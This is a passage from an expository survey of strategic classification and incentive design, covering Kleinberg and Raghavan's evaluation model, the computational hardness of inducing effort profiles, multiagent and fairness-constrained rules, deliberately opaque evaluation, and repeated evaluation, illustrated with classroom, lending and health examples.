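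The substitutes differ in two ways. Hermalin and Katz's agent randomises among other actions and saves on the average cost of effort, while Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent divides effort among other actions and uses the effort saved to raise the score. Hermalin and Katz's mixture must also reproduce the desired action's outcome probabilities exactly. As Sekiguchi explains, a contract can therefore bring about any action whose outcome probabilities no mixture of the others can reproduce, however costly the action is to the agent. This condition is not enough for a monotone rule. In the essay example, copying always leaves some overlap, so it can never reproduce the features of original writing, but it can exceed them. The test for monotone contracts is therefore the closer parallel to Kleinberg and Raghavan's test.

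Kleinberg and Raghavan also argue that standard economic models typically concern a single action and a single outcome, though this is less true of multitask models. Their more distinctive contribution is an exact test for whether the evaluator can get the effort profile she wants, whereas multitask models are used to find the best compromise.

"Linear" also means different things in the two fields. A linear contract has only one number to adjust, the agent's share of the reward. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions that lead with certainty to rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. No linear contract makes the agent choose the second action, because he prefers the first at shares below 40% and the third at higher shares. He does choose the second if the contract pays slightly more than 1 for any reward of 3 or above.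 This contract is monotone, meaning that it never pays less for a higher reward, so monotone contracts can induce actions that linear ones cannot.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's linear rules have a separate weight for each feature, which makes them much more flexible. The nearest equivalent in a contract is a separate payment for each outcome. The agent's expected pay is the sum of these payments, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. So if we treat the probabilities as features and the payments as weights, every contract is a linear rule for a risk-neutral agent.

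A weighted sum of the features is enough because the evaluator can choose the weights and effort has diminishing returns. At the target profile, the agent compares how much a little more of each action would add to the score. The evaluator can set the weights to give the features any combination of non-negative returns at that point. Because returns diminish, the score is concave in effort, so if no small change of effort benefits the agent, no large change does either.

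Holmström and Milgrom's argument for linear pay assumes that the agent dislikes risk, and Carroll's assumes that the principal does not know all of the agent's options. Neither argument applies to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because the agent faces no risk and the evaluator knows every action and what it produces. The evaluator also loses nothing by choosing a linear rule, because a teacher can give a high grade without spending anything, whereas an employer who uses a simple contract may have to pay more for the same work.

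## How hard is it to find the best effort profile that can be produced?

A teacher can use Kleinberg and Raghavan's test to check whether she can produce a particular effort profile, but she may not have just one in mind. A language teacher might accept reading, writing and speaking practice in many proportions, prefer some mixtures to others, and object only to memorising model answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan model such an evaluator with a set $D$ of acceptable actions and an objective $g(x)$, the value she places on each effort profile $x$. She looks for the highest-value incentivizable profile that puts no effort outside $D$. They assume that $g$ is concave, so a blend of two profiles is worth at least the average of their values, which suits an evaluator who likes variety. Without concavity, the search could be hard even if she could incentivize every profile.

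### Checking the combinations

Suppose the language course has a reading test, a writing test and a speaking test, and each score equals its input. A unit of practice in one skill adds 3 to the score on that skill's test. Students can also memorise model essays or stock phrases. A unit of effort spent on model essays adds 2 to both the reading and writing scores, and a unit spent on stock phrases adds 2 to both the writing and speaking scores.

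The teacher can get students to practise any one skill by grading only that test. She cannot get them to practise both reading and writing, because half a unit of each adds 1.5 to both scores, and memorising essays does the same with only three quarters of a unit. She cannot get them to practise both writing and speaking for the same reason. She can get them to practise both reading and speaking, because no shortcut raises both scores. If those two tests count equally and the writing test counts for nothing, each unit of practice in either skill adds 1.5 to the grade, while each unit of memorising adds 1. This still works if the writing test counts for up to a fifth of the grade.

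Suppose the teacher values a profile at $\sqrt r+\sqrt w+\sqrt s$, where $r$, $w$ and $s$ are the amounts of reading, writing and speaking practice, and the student has one unit of effort. An equal split among all three would be worth 1.73, but the teacher cannot get the student to choose it. The best profile she can get is half reading and half speaking, worth 1.41, while putting all the effort into a single skill is worth 1. As with other mixtures, she still depends on the student to break a tie in her favor.

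Theorem 3 implies that an evaluator who can induce a set of actions together can also induce any subset of it. Removing actions from the set leaves fewer mixtures for the agent to replace, so a substitutability of 1 cannot fall. So an evaluator can keep all effort inside $D$ exactly when she can induce at least one action in $D$ by itself.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's Theorem 5 gives a condition under which the evaluator can do better than settle for a single action. If she can induce all the actions in $D$ together, she can induce any division of the effort budget among them. She can then maximize $g$ over all the divisions without considering incentives, which is a routine calculation, and afterwards find the weights that induce the best division.

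If she cannot induce all of $D$ but the list is short, she can use a linear program to test whether each subset can be induced, maximize $g$ over each one that can, and keep the best result. Fifteen acceptable actions have 32,767 non-empty subsets, which a computer can check easily, but fifty have more than $10^{15}$. She can skip some subsets, because if reading and writing cannot be induced together, neither can any larger set that contains both. For long lists, though, the theorem shows that the problem is NP-hard for some concave objectives.

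### Turning a graph into a grading problem

The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest *independent set* in a graph, which is known to be NP-hard. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and an independent set is a group of these points with no line between any two.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn any graph into an evaluation problem. Each point becomes an acceptable action with its own feature, and a unit of the action adds 3 to that feature. Each line becomes an unwanted action, and a unit of it adds 2 to the feature of each point it joins. This method produces the language course from three points in a row. A single line produces the earlier classroom, except that cheating and copying are acceptable and studying is not.

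Suppose a set of acceptable actions includes two whose points are joined by a line. As with reading and writing, $\tfrac34$ of a unit of the unwanted action on that line can replace half a unit of each. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the substitute as $\tfrac23$ of a unit, but that would add only $\tfrac43$ to each feature, when $\tfrac32$ is needed. Their conclusion that no monotone rule can induce the set still holds, because $\tfrac34$ of a unit is also less than the one unit it replaces.

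Now suppose that no two points in the set are joined. One unit of effort spread over these actions adds 3 in total to their features. Each line touches at most one of the points, so a unit of an unwanted action adds at most 2 to that total, and a unit of an acceptable action adds at most 3. Any substitute therefore takes at least one unit of effort, so the evaluator can induce the set.

The sets that she can induce are therefore exactly the independent sets of the graph. If she wants the agent to use as many acceptable actions as possible, she has to find the largest independent set. Counting actions treats a little effort the same as a lot, but smoother objectives can be just as hard to optimize. Suppose she wants to minimize the sum of squared efforts, which rewards spreading effort out. With $k$ actions and a budget $B$, an equal split gives the smallest sum, $B^2/k$. This sum shrinks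 as $k$ grows, so the best profile again uses a largest independent set.

In the worst case, even approximating the best profile is hard. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) cites a classic result about *cliques*, which are sets of points that are all joined to one another. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the size of the largest clique in a graph of $n$ points within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon>0$. Swapping the joined and unjoined pairs turns cliques into independent sets, so the same limit applies to the largest number of actions an evaluator can induce. Inducing a single action is already within a factor of $n$ of the best, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

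Contract design is similarly hard when an agent can take several actions at once and each action adds less to the reward the more actions the agent has already taken. For this case, *Combinatorial Contract Design* reports that no efficient algorithm that looks up the reward for one set of actions at a time can approximate the best contract within any constant factor, unless P equals NP.

### Two good rules with a bad average

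An evaluator may also care about the rule itself. She might want to spread the weight over many features to reduce noise, or choose weights that fit past data. Finding such a rule is much easier when the good rules form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two good rules is also good.

When the evaluator wants only one action, that action must add at least as much to the score at the target profile as each alternative does. These conditions are linear in the weights, so the set of good rules is convex. In the earlier classroom example, the good rules were a single range of test weights, from one third to two thirds.

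With two acceptable actions, the set can split into separate pieces. This happens in the graph with a single line, which is that classroom with the teacher's wishes reversed, when each feature equals its input. The agent then avoids the unwanted action only if one feature has at least two thirds of the weight. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both work, but their average weights the features equally, and the agent then puts all its effort into the unwanted action.

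When features equal their inputs, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 give a good rule in this example, so Kleinberg and Raghavan are wrong to describe the good rules as those that use only one feature. Their description would be right if features grew like the square root of their inputs. The return per unit of input would then grow without limit as the input approached zero, so the agent would always raise every feature with nonzero weight, and the unwanted action takes the least effort to raise both.

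Those two good rules produce different actions, so it is not very surprising that their average fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give an example in which two rules produce the same two actions in different proportions, and their average still fails. We can set it in a classroom with a project, a test and homework. A unit of project work adds 1 to the project's input. A unit of studying adds 1 to the test's input and 1 to the homework's input. A unit of cheating adds 2 to the test's input only, and a unit of copying adds 2 to the homework's input only. An input of $s$ gives a score of $1-e^{-s}$ on the project or the test, and $1-e^{-2s}$ on the homework. The student has one unit of effort, and the teacher wants some project work and some studying, but no cheating or copying.

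| Rule | Weight on project | Weight on test | Weight on homework | Project work | Studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.51 needed | 0.57 needed |

Studying is as good as both cheating and copying only when a little more input to the test raises the grade as much as a little more input to the homework. Under the average rule, this happens when the student does 0.57 units of studying. Project work is then equally rewarding only if the student does 0.51 units of it. Together these take about 1.08 units of effort, which is more than the 1 unit the student has.

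Under the average rule, the student's best choice is about 0.47 units of project work, at most 0.52 of studying and at least 0.011 of copying, so as little as 1% of the effort may go to copying. A teacher would hardly notice this, but an algorithm that assumes the set is convex could return a rule that fails to meet her exact requirement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* finds that pass-or-fail classifiers generally lead to non-convex problems too.

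### Fitting a rule to past data

Suppose the teacher has records of former students' scores and how they did later. She wants the weights that predict later success with the smallest squared error, but she will only consider rules that keep current students' effort acceptable.

If she wants only one action, this is least-squares regression with linear constraints, which a computer solves quickly. The constraints may reduce accuracy. In the classroom where cheating and copying add 3, if the best fit to the data gives the test a weight of 0.8, she has to lower it to two thirds or slightly less.

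Fitting a rule need not be much harder when several actions are acceptable. When features equal their inputs, the student always has a best response that uses only one action. The teacher can therefore solve one constrained regression for each acceptable action and keep the rule that fits best.

Diminishing returns can make the problem much harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan point to cases in which the good rules are exactly those that use at most $k$ features, and choosing the $k$ features that best fit a dataset is NP-hard. One such case occurs when each feature is the square root of its input, each acceptable action adds $k$ to its own feature's input, and one unwanted action adds 1 to every input. The student raises every feature that carries weight, and when there are more than $k$ of them, doing so takes less effort with the unwanted action.

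### Maximizing total improvement

An insurer who wants safer roads might tolerate some wasted effort if drivers become safer on average. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, look for the rule that most raises the average true quality of a population whose members start with different features.

In Haghtalab and colleagues' main model, true quality is a weighted sum of a person's features. The evaluator knows the weights but sees only some of the features. Changing one's features costs $c$ per unit of straight-line distance, so improving two features together costs less than improving them one after the other. They give the example of reading novels, which builds vocabulary, writing and critical analysis at once.

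If the score is a weighted sum, the best rule gives each visible feature its weight in true quality and ignores the hidden features. People move in the direction of the rule's weights, which is the visible direction closest to that of true quality, much as in Baker's model. The evaluator does not need to know where people start. But the theorem is little help in predicting how much they improve, because the reward and the cost are both proportional to distance, so people either stay where they are or keep improving without limit. The choice of weights is more robust, since the same weights would be best if everyone could move only a fixed distance.

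People's starting points matter a lot when they only need to pass a threshold. If passing is worth 1, only people within a distance of $1/c$ below the threshold will try to reach it, and they stop once they get there. The total gain depends on how well the rule's direction matches true quality, how many people are within that distance, and how far they have to move.

One of Haghtalab and colleagues' examples shows how badly the closest direction can do. Suppose that safe driving depends equally on attention, training and smooth braking, and the insurer can see only the last two. Nobody has any training, and braking scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Drivers will move a distance of 1 for a discount. A discount for one unit of training moves everyone and raises average quality by 0.58. A discount based equally on training and braking has a better direction, but it moves only about 7%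 of drivers and raises average quality by at most 0.03.

Finding the best threshold therefore involves finding where many people fall just below it, and closely related problems are hard even to approximate. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a tool that finds the most crowded band for any required match with true quality, and that random noise smooths the distribution of features. Under these assumptions, their algorithm achieves at least a quarter of the best possible gain, minus a small error. It tries a range of directions, uses the tool to find the most crowded band in each, and also tries raising each threshold by half the distance people are willing to move.

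The guarantee of a quarter comes from the extra thresholds. If at least half of the people in a band have to cover half the maximum distance or more, the total movement is at least a quarter of what it would be if everyone moved the full distance. Otherwise, at least half of them are closer than that, and raising the threshold makes them go further. The guarantee depends on how well the tool works, since the tool handles the hardest part of the problem. Without it, the evaluator can keep the direction from the linear case and search only for a good cut-off, but the guarantee drops to $1/(4rc)$ of the best gain, where $r$ is the largest distance of anyone's features from the origin. In the driving example, this fraction is one fortieth.

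The evaluator can estimate the distribution from a sample of people taken before they respond to the rule. The sample size needed grows with the number of visible features, not the number of hidden ones. She still has to know how every feature affects true quality, and the model assumes the same cost of change for everyone.

If the designer sees every feature and people are either qualified or not, she should use the true standard as her rule, because everyone who finds the reward worth the effort will meet it. This can fail when quality comes in degrees. Suppose crossing a line raises quality from 0 to 0.1. If the reward equals true quality, only people within 0.1 of the line will cross it, while a reward of 1 would lead everyone within a distance of 1 to cross.

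A bank may care more about making good loans than about average quality. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies how to approve as many qualified applicants as possible while approving few or no unqualified ones. Suppose the bank picks its criteria from a list, and each applicant meets whichever of the chosen criteria takes the least effort, either by gaming it or by becoming creditworthy. If the bank refuses to make any bad loans, the problem is easy. The bank can start with all the criteria and drop any that some applicant would meet by gaming, since that applicant would choose the same criterion from any shorter list that included it. Repeating this until nobody games leaves the longest list that prevents gaming, which lets the most people qualify.

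If the bank tolerates a limited number of bad loans, keeping a criterion that a few people game may be worthwhile. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that choosing the best list of criteria then becomes computationally hard. In their linear model, the problem is NP-hard even with no bad loans allowed if the bank can use any rule instead of choosing from a list.

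## Can one rule work for people who differ, or who do not know the rule?

Two students take the same course. For both of them, a unit of studying adds 2 to the test score and 2 to the homework score. The first student gains 5 on the test from a unit of cheating and 2.5 on the homework from a unit of copying. The second gains 2.5 from cheating and 5 from copying. If each score is the sum of these gains and the grade is a weighted average of the two scores, the first student studies only when the test counts for 20% to 40% of the grade, and the second only when it counts for 60% to 80%. The teacher could get either student to study if that student were the only one in the course, but no single weighting works for both.

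Letting the students choose their formula does not help. If they can choose between a test weight of 0.3 and one of 0.7, the first student will choose 0.7 and cheat, which earns him 3.5 per unit of effort instead of 2. The teacher could assign the formulas herself if she knew which student was which, but Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* that regulation often requires one decision rule for all groups, out of concern about discrimination.

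A different kind of rule, which sets the grade to the lower of the two scores, works for both students. The lower score cannot exceed a weighted average of the two. With a test weight of 0.3, the first student's average is at most 2, and he reaches 2 only by studying the whole time. With a test weight of 0.7, the same is true of the second student. Full-time study gives each of them 2 on both scores, so each earns a grade of 2, the highest possible for either.

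### Who can imitate whom?

*Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to many agents under one rule. In its classroom example, studying adds 4 to one student's test score and $p$ to his homework score, while cheating adds 9 to his homework score alone. For the other student, the two scores are swapped. When $p=6$, equal weights get both students to study, because studying adds 10 to the total and cheating adds 9. When $p=4$, no weighted sum works, but grading each student on the lower of his two scores does. When $p=1$, no monotone rule works.

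To see why, suppose $p=1$ and the first student splits his effort equally between studying and cheating. He scores 2 on the test and 5 on the homework, both higher than the second student's honest scores of 1 and 4. A monotone rule that keeps the first student honest must rank his honest scores, 4 and 1, above 1 and 4. By the same argument, one that keeps the second student honest must rank 1 and 4 above 4 and 1, so no monotone rule can keep both honest. In this example, weighted sums fail when $p$ is below 5, and all monotone rules fail when it is below 4.

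The general test uses the same reasoning. It starts by choosing one acceptable effort profile for each agent, and the scores from that profile are the agent's target scores. One agent can *imitate* another if some unacceptable profile gives him scores at least as high as the other's target scores. The imitation is *strict* if he can exceed all of them. An agent who can imitate another must earn at least as high a grade as the other when both behave well, or he would imitate instead. If the imitation is strict, his grade must be higher. No grades can meet these conditions if there is a circle of agents who can each imitate the next, with at least one strict imitation among them, because an agent's grade would have to be higher than itself. Alon and colleagues prove that such circles are the only obstacle. If some choice of acceptable profiles avoids them, the evaluator can rank the agents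 so that nobody ranks below a person he can imitate. She then bases each person's grade on the highest-ranked agent whose target scores that person has matched.

Such rules can do far better than weighted sums. Suppose a hundred students each have one unit of effort and their own subject in an ordered list. Honest work adds 2 to a student's score in their own subject, while shortcuts add 5 to the score in any later subject or 1 in any earlier one. No weighted sum can get more than one student to work honestly. But the teacher can give the top grade for a score of 2 in the first subject, the next grade for a 2 in the second, and so on. Students cannot reach 2 in any subject before their own, so all hundred must work honestly to get the best grade available to them.

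The ranking rule, though, requires the teacher to know accurately what every type of student can do, because a student who falls slightly short of a threshold can lose a whole rank. Weighted sums are less abrupt and closer to ordinary grading.

They can also be easier to find. If the evaluator wants the same specified profile from everyone, efficient algorithms can find a suitable rule of either kind or show that none exists. If she accepts any mixture of approved actions, the problem is NP-complete in general but tractable when the number of features is fixed. The two kinds of rule differ most when she cannot get every agent to behave well and wants as many as possible to do so. Choosing the best monotone rule is then NP-complete even with two features, because it amounts to finding the fewest agents whose removal breaks every circle of imitation.

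Choosing the best weighted sum remains tractable if the number of features is fixed. For the two students at the start of this section, behaviour changes only at test weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the teacher can try one weight in each interval. With more features, the weights at which behaviour changes form planes that divide the space of rules into cells, and an algorithm checks one rule in each cell. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features, but most courses combine only a few scores.

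### When people only need to pass

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* models applicants who want only to pass and look for the easiest way to close a known gap between their score and the pass mark. The evaluator may prefer one real improvement to another, as a doctor may prefer patients to change their diet rather than take medication.

The model also allows features to affect one another. Suppose a unit of exercise improves a patient's weight by 0.5 and directly improves blood pressure by 0.2, and each unit of improvement in weight improves blood pressure by 0.4. The total effect of exercise on blood pressure is $0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.4$. A score that adds the improvements in weight and blood pressure therefore rises by 0.9 for each unit of exercise, although the doctor never measures exercise. In general, the total effect of one feature on another is the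 sum of the contributions of all causal paths from the first to the second, and each path's contribution is the product of the effects along it.

Let $v_f$ be the total amount that a unit of effort on feature $f$ adds to the score, and let $a$ be the gap to the pass mark. The applicant chooses the efforts $e_f$ that cost least while satisfying

$$\sum_f v_fe_f\ \ge\ a.$$

Suppose a desirable feature contributes 3 points per unit of effort, an undesirable feature contributes 2, and the applicant needs 13 more points. He can put 4.33 units into the desirable feature, or 3 units into the desirable feature and 2 into the undesirable one. If every unit costs the same, the first plan is better for him because it takes 4.33 units in total instead of 5. As in the classroom, when costs are linear, people put all their effort into the feature with the highest contribution per unit of cost.

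If the cost is the sum of the squared efforts, the first plan costs 18.8 and the second only 13. Like the student who tires of each activity, the applicant does best to divide effort in proportion to the contributions, 3 to 2. The paper measures the desirable share by comparing the length of the desirable part of the effort vector with the length of the whole, which gives

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+2^2}}\approx0.83.$$

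This measure makes the result look better than a simple count of units, of which only 60% are desirable.

Under both linear and squared costs, people close to the pass mark and people far from it divide their effort in the same proportions. Differences in cost between people matter more. If the undesirable effort costs one person half as much, that person abandons the desirable feature completely under linear costs, while under squared costs the desirable share falls to 0.6. An evaluator of a mixed population is therefore less likely to see all-or-nothing responses when effort becomes gradually more tiring.

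### Acting on an uncertain rule

The same paper lets applicants be unsure how much each kind of effort will help. Suppose that an applicant's beliefs about the contributions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the applicant wants at least a given chance of passing. The efforts must then satisfy

$$\mu^{\mathsf T}e-z\sqrt{e^{\mathsf T}\Sigma e}\ \ge\ a,$$

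where $z$ is 1.645 for a 95% chance and rises with the certainty the applicant wants. The expected gain has to exceed the gap by a safety margin, and effort on poorly understood features requires a larger margin.

In the example with contributions of 3 and 2 and squared costs, suppose the applicant is unsure only about how much the desirable feature contributes, with a standard deviation of 1. To have a 95% chance of passing, he must treat that feature as contributing only $3-1.645=1.355$. The desirable share then falls from 0.83 to 0.56. If he is instead unsure only about the undesirable feature's contribution, the share rises to 0.99. An evaluator who wants people to work on particular features should therefore be clear about how much those features count.

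Uncertainty about the rule can also make people with linear costs spread their effort. Suppose each unit of effort on either of two features raises an applicant's score by 2 on average, with independent standard deviations of 1, and he wants his expected gain to exceed the gap he must close by one standard deviation. Closing a gap of 1 takes one unit of effort on a single feature, but only 0.77 units if he divides it equally, because the errors partly cancel.

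More effort cannot always buy more certainty. Doubling every effort doubles both the expected gain and its standard deviation, so the ratio between them does not change. The chance of passing can approach, but never reach,

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\mu^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. (The paper's lemma prints the inverse of $\Phi$, but its derivation requires $\Phi$ itself.) With one feature of mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the limit is 97.7%. With two independent features like this, it is 99.8%.

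These results assume that people are unsure either about the rule or about how features affect one another, but not both. If they are unsure about both, finding their best effort is no longer a convex problem. Few people are likely to solve it, so predictions that assume they do are less convincing.

### Rewarding healthy habits without measuring them

The paper applies the model to heart disease. The desirable features are four habits: alcohol consumption, diet, physical activity and smoking. The less desirable ones are four conditions that patients can treat directly: diabetes, high blood lipids, high blood pressure and obesity. All features run from 0 to 1, where higher is healthier. The doctor can measure the conditions but not the habits, which patients often misreport. The table shows how much a unit of improvement in each habit contributes under four rules, each counting a single condition.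 Direct treatment of that condition contributes 1. The last column gives the desirable share these contributions produce when patients know the rule and have squared costs.

| Condition that the rule counts | Alcohol | Diet | Activity | Smoking | Desirable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| High blood lipids | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| High blood pressure | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
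| Obesity | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 |

Patients put most of their effort into habits that the doctor never sees. The paper attributes this to each habit affecting several conditions, but a rule that counts one condition gives no credit for effects on the others. Habits get a high share of effort because the costs are squared, which leads patients to spread effort over all the habits that help. No habit in the table contributes as much as direct treatment, so patients would rely entirely on treatment if costs were linear and equal.

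A rule that counts all four conditions equally would make better use of the habits' wide effects. Diet would contribute 0.85 and treating any one condition only 0.25, so patients would choose diet even with linear costs. With squared costs, the desirable share would rise to 0.93. Studying has the same advantage in the classroom.

In the paper's simulations, the desirable share falls under all four rules as patients become less sure which conditions count. The effect of a habit that influences four conditions depends on four uncertain weights. If the weights are independent and equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the effect is 1.69 times as large for a unit of better diet as for a unit of treatment. Patients who want a high chance of passing therefore shift towards treatment. Uncertainty makes no difference to those who will accept an even chance, because they consider only the average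 contributions.

The numbers are more useful for illustrating the model than for predicting patients' behaviour. They come from a 2024 survey that asked medical experts whether each link was causal. The paper converts the strength of their agreement into the size of the effect, but experts can agree completely that a habit has a small effect. The simulations also assume that a unit of improvement takes the same effort for every habit and every treatment.

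### Learning the rule from friends

People who cannot see a bank's lending rule may ask friends who have already applied. Bechavod and colleagues model groups that learn this way. Each group observes its members' features and scores and fits a linear rule to them. If everyone in a group has the same value of some feature, the group cannot learn how much that feature counts. Its members are then cautious and make no effort to change that feature.

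An evaluator who wants the greatest total improvement should account for these blind spots. In one of Bechavod and colleagues' examples, three features have true values of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The first group can learn only about the first and third features, and the second group only about the second and third. Every feature takes the same effort to change. Total improvement is 1.11 if the evaluator weights the features by their true values, and 1.15 if she uses equal weights of the same overall size. Giving the third feature extra weight helps, even though it is the least valuable, because both groups respond to it.

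Maximising total improvement can make one group worse off. In another example, only the second of two features has true value. One group finds it hard to improve both features together and understands only the difference between their weights. The evaluator can move this group in the right direction by putting a negative weight on the first feature and a positive weight on the second. The other group can learn only about the first feature, so it sees a penalty and lowers that feature. Its members also lower the second feature, because they find it easier to change both in the same direction than to change one alone. The first group's quality rises by 2.11, while the second group's falls by 0.16.

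The harm in this example depends on a negative weight, which Kleinberg and Raghavan do not allow, and on the groups' very different costs. Bechavod and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are a constant multiple of the other's, the rule with the greatest total improvement never harms either group, however different their information is. The rule also harms neither group if they learn about entirely separate aspects of it. Different information can still make one group improve much more than the other.

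Bechavod and colleagues simulated such gaps using two public datasets, one on credit in Taiwan and one on American adults. They divided each population by characteristics that might shape friendships and assumed that changing one's features was equally hard for every group. In the credit data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 between people aged up to 25 and older people, but only 0.05 between education groups. In the American data, it was 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else. The datasets do not record who talks to whom or what anyone knows about lending rules, so the simulations show how large the gaps could be if people learned only from others in their own group.

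Publishing the rule removes the risk of harm if the evaluator uses the true values as weights. When everyone knows such a rule, every group improves, however hard its members find it to change. Those weights also help accuracy, so a bank that cares mainly about prediction has a reason to publish its rule if it also wants better applicants.

### Equal encouragement for different groups

A regulator may care which groups a rule encourages to make desirable efforts, as well as how much total improvement it produces. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) combines learning from peers with features that cause one another. An outside party, such as a regulator, specifies how desirable effort on each feature is and how to measure differences between groups. The evaluator chooses how large a difference to tolerate, then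 looks for the rule within that limit that is most accurate or produces the greatest total improvement.

In the example with three features, such a limit can make both groups worse off. Suppose the regulator considers the first two features desirable and wants both groups to make the same effort on each. Each of these features is known to only one group, so the evaluator can achieve equality only by giving both features a weight of zero. All the weight then goes to the third feature, and each group's improvement falls from 0.58 to 0.33. A regulator who compared the groups' total desirable effort would have found no difference under the original rule.

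If the regulator considers only the third feature desirable, equality requires no trade-off, because both groups already respond to the rule in the same way on that feature. Efthymiou and colleagues find a similar pattern in simulations with the American data, treating education, occupation and type of employer as desirable features. When changing features is equally hard for all groups, limiting the differences between well-educated and less-educated people reduces accuracy the most, and accuracy recovers slowly as the limit loosens. Limiting differences by age or country reduces accuracy much less. When the difficulty also varies between groups, strict limits on differences by age or country greatly reduce accuracy too, but it recovers faster than it does for education.

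Measures that treat both groups alike, such as the sum of absolute differences in effort, lead to convex problems, which a computer can solve efficiently. A regulator may instead want to prevent only a bias towards the privileged group. Efthymiou and colleagues show that this can make the set of permitted rules non-convex. They suggest searching only within an ellipsoid of permitted rules. The evaluator may then miss the best permitted rule, but they bound how much she can lose.

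### The case for deliberate opacity

Some evaluators deliberately keep people uncertain about how they will be judged. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they could not predict the questions. They also describe how American law schools exploited a magazine ranking whose weights were published. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

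Ederer and colleagues model two types of worker and two tasks. Each type finds a different task easier, and only the worker knows which type he is. The employer wants effort on both tasks. She could make one type willing to balance his effort by paying more for the task he finds harder, but the other type, who finds that task easier, would take the same contract and do only that task. They prove that no menu of open linear contracts can get both types to work on both tasks. The two students at the start of this section exploit a choice of formulas in much the same way.

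Their solution is the public lottery described earlier, in which a coin toss decides which task pays more. Let the better-paid task earn $\beta$ per unit of performance and the other $k\beta$, and let $r$ be the worker's aversion to risk. If the harder task costs him $\lambda$ times as much effort as the easier one, and he works on both, the gap between his two efforts is

$$\frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}.$$

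The worker insures himself against the coin toss by balancing his efforts, so the gap shrinks as he becomes more averse to risk or as the two possible contracts become more different. If $\lambda=1.2$, lowering $k$ from 0.5 to 0 cuts the gap to a sixth of its size.

In the classroom, the effect of a coin toss depends on how far apart the two weightings are. When the students know the test weight is one half, the first student cheats the whole time. If a coin decides between test weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and he has a constant risk aversion of 1, measured in points of the final grade, he cheats about 55% of the time and studies for the rest. If the coin decides between grading only the test and grading only the homework, he cheats 8% of the time. The second student copies just as much in each case. Neither stops gaming completely, because a small amount of gaming raises the expected grade and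 adds very little risk.

Ederer and colleagues show that the lottery is not always worth the extra risk. An open contract is better for the employer if she knows which task the worker finds easier, if he dislikes risk too little to work on both tasks, or if she values balance too little. The lottery is better than every menu of open linear contracts when balance is valuable enough and, for example, each type of worker only slightly prefers one task. It is also better when workers strongly dislike risk and the performance measures have little noise.

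Their comparison leaves out open nonlinear contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that for any such lottery, some open nonlinear contract would give both types of worker the same expected utility from every choice of effort and cost the employer less. They prefer the lottery because the nonlinear contract would be hard to describe and understand. This is a reasonable argument against a complicated pay schedule, but it is weak in the classroom, where grading on the lower of the two scores is easy to explain and leads both students to study the whole time without a lottery. The case for a lottery is stronger if scores are noisy, because students graded on the lower score would then lose marks for bad luck on either one.

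Keeping the rule vague can affect groups unequally. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies people who see the rule's weights with random errors, where one group can change its features more easily than the other. If people treat the weights they see as correct, the group that can change more easily gains more when the errors are small. But it also reacts more strongly to the errors, so as they grow it wastes more effort and eventually does worse than the other group.

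People who combine the information with earlier beliefs react more cautiously. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap between such groups is often smallest when the evaluator reveals an intermediate amount. This is a poor reason to be vague, because the gap can also close when neither group gains much. In one of their settings, the true weights on two features are 1 and 0.5, but people initially believe they are −0.5 and −2. The groups' average gains in score become equal, at only 0.06 points each, when people give a weight of about 0.66 to the evaluator's information and the rest to their earlier beliefs. If the evaluator published the exact rule, the group with lower costs would gain 0.75 points and the other 0.33.

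## Does repeated evaluation make more kinds of effort achievable?

If cheating and copying are easy enough, a teacher who grades her students only once cannot get them to study. But a student who studies for one exam still knows the material at the next, while a student who cheats has to cheat again. Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021), in *Stateful Strategic Regression*, show that this difference can make studying worthwhile over several exams even when no grading formula could make it worthwhile for a single exam.

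### A second exam

Harris and colleagues repeat Kleinberg and Raghavan's game for $T$ rounds. Before the first round, the teacher announces a grading formula for every round. The student has one unit of effort in each round, cannot save it for later, and wants the highest total grade. Part of the effort carries over into a lasting *state*, such as knowledge. If $e_i$ lists the student's efforts in round $i$, the state at the start of round $t$ is

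$$s_t=s_0+\Omega\,(e_1+\dots+e_{t-1}),$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state and $\Omega$ is a diagonal matrix with the share of each action's effort that carries over. The scores in round $t$ depend on $s_t+e_t$. In the classroom, the share is 1 for studying and 0 for cheating and copying.

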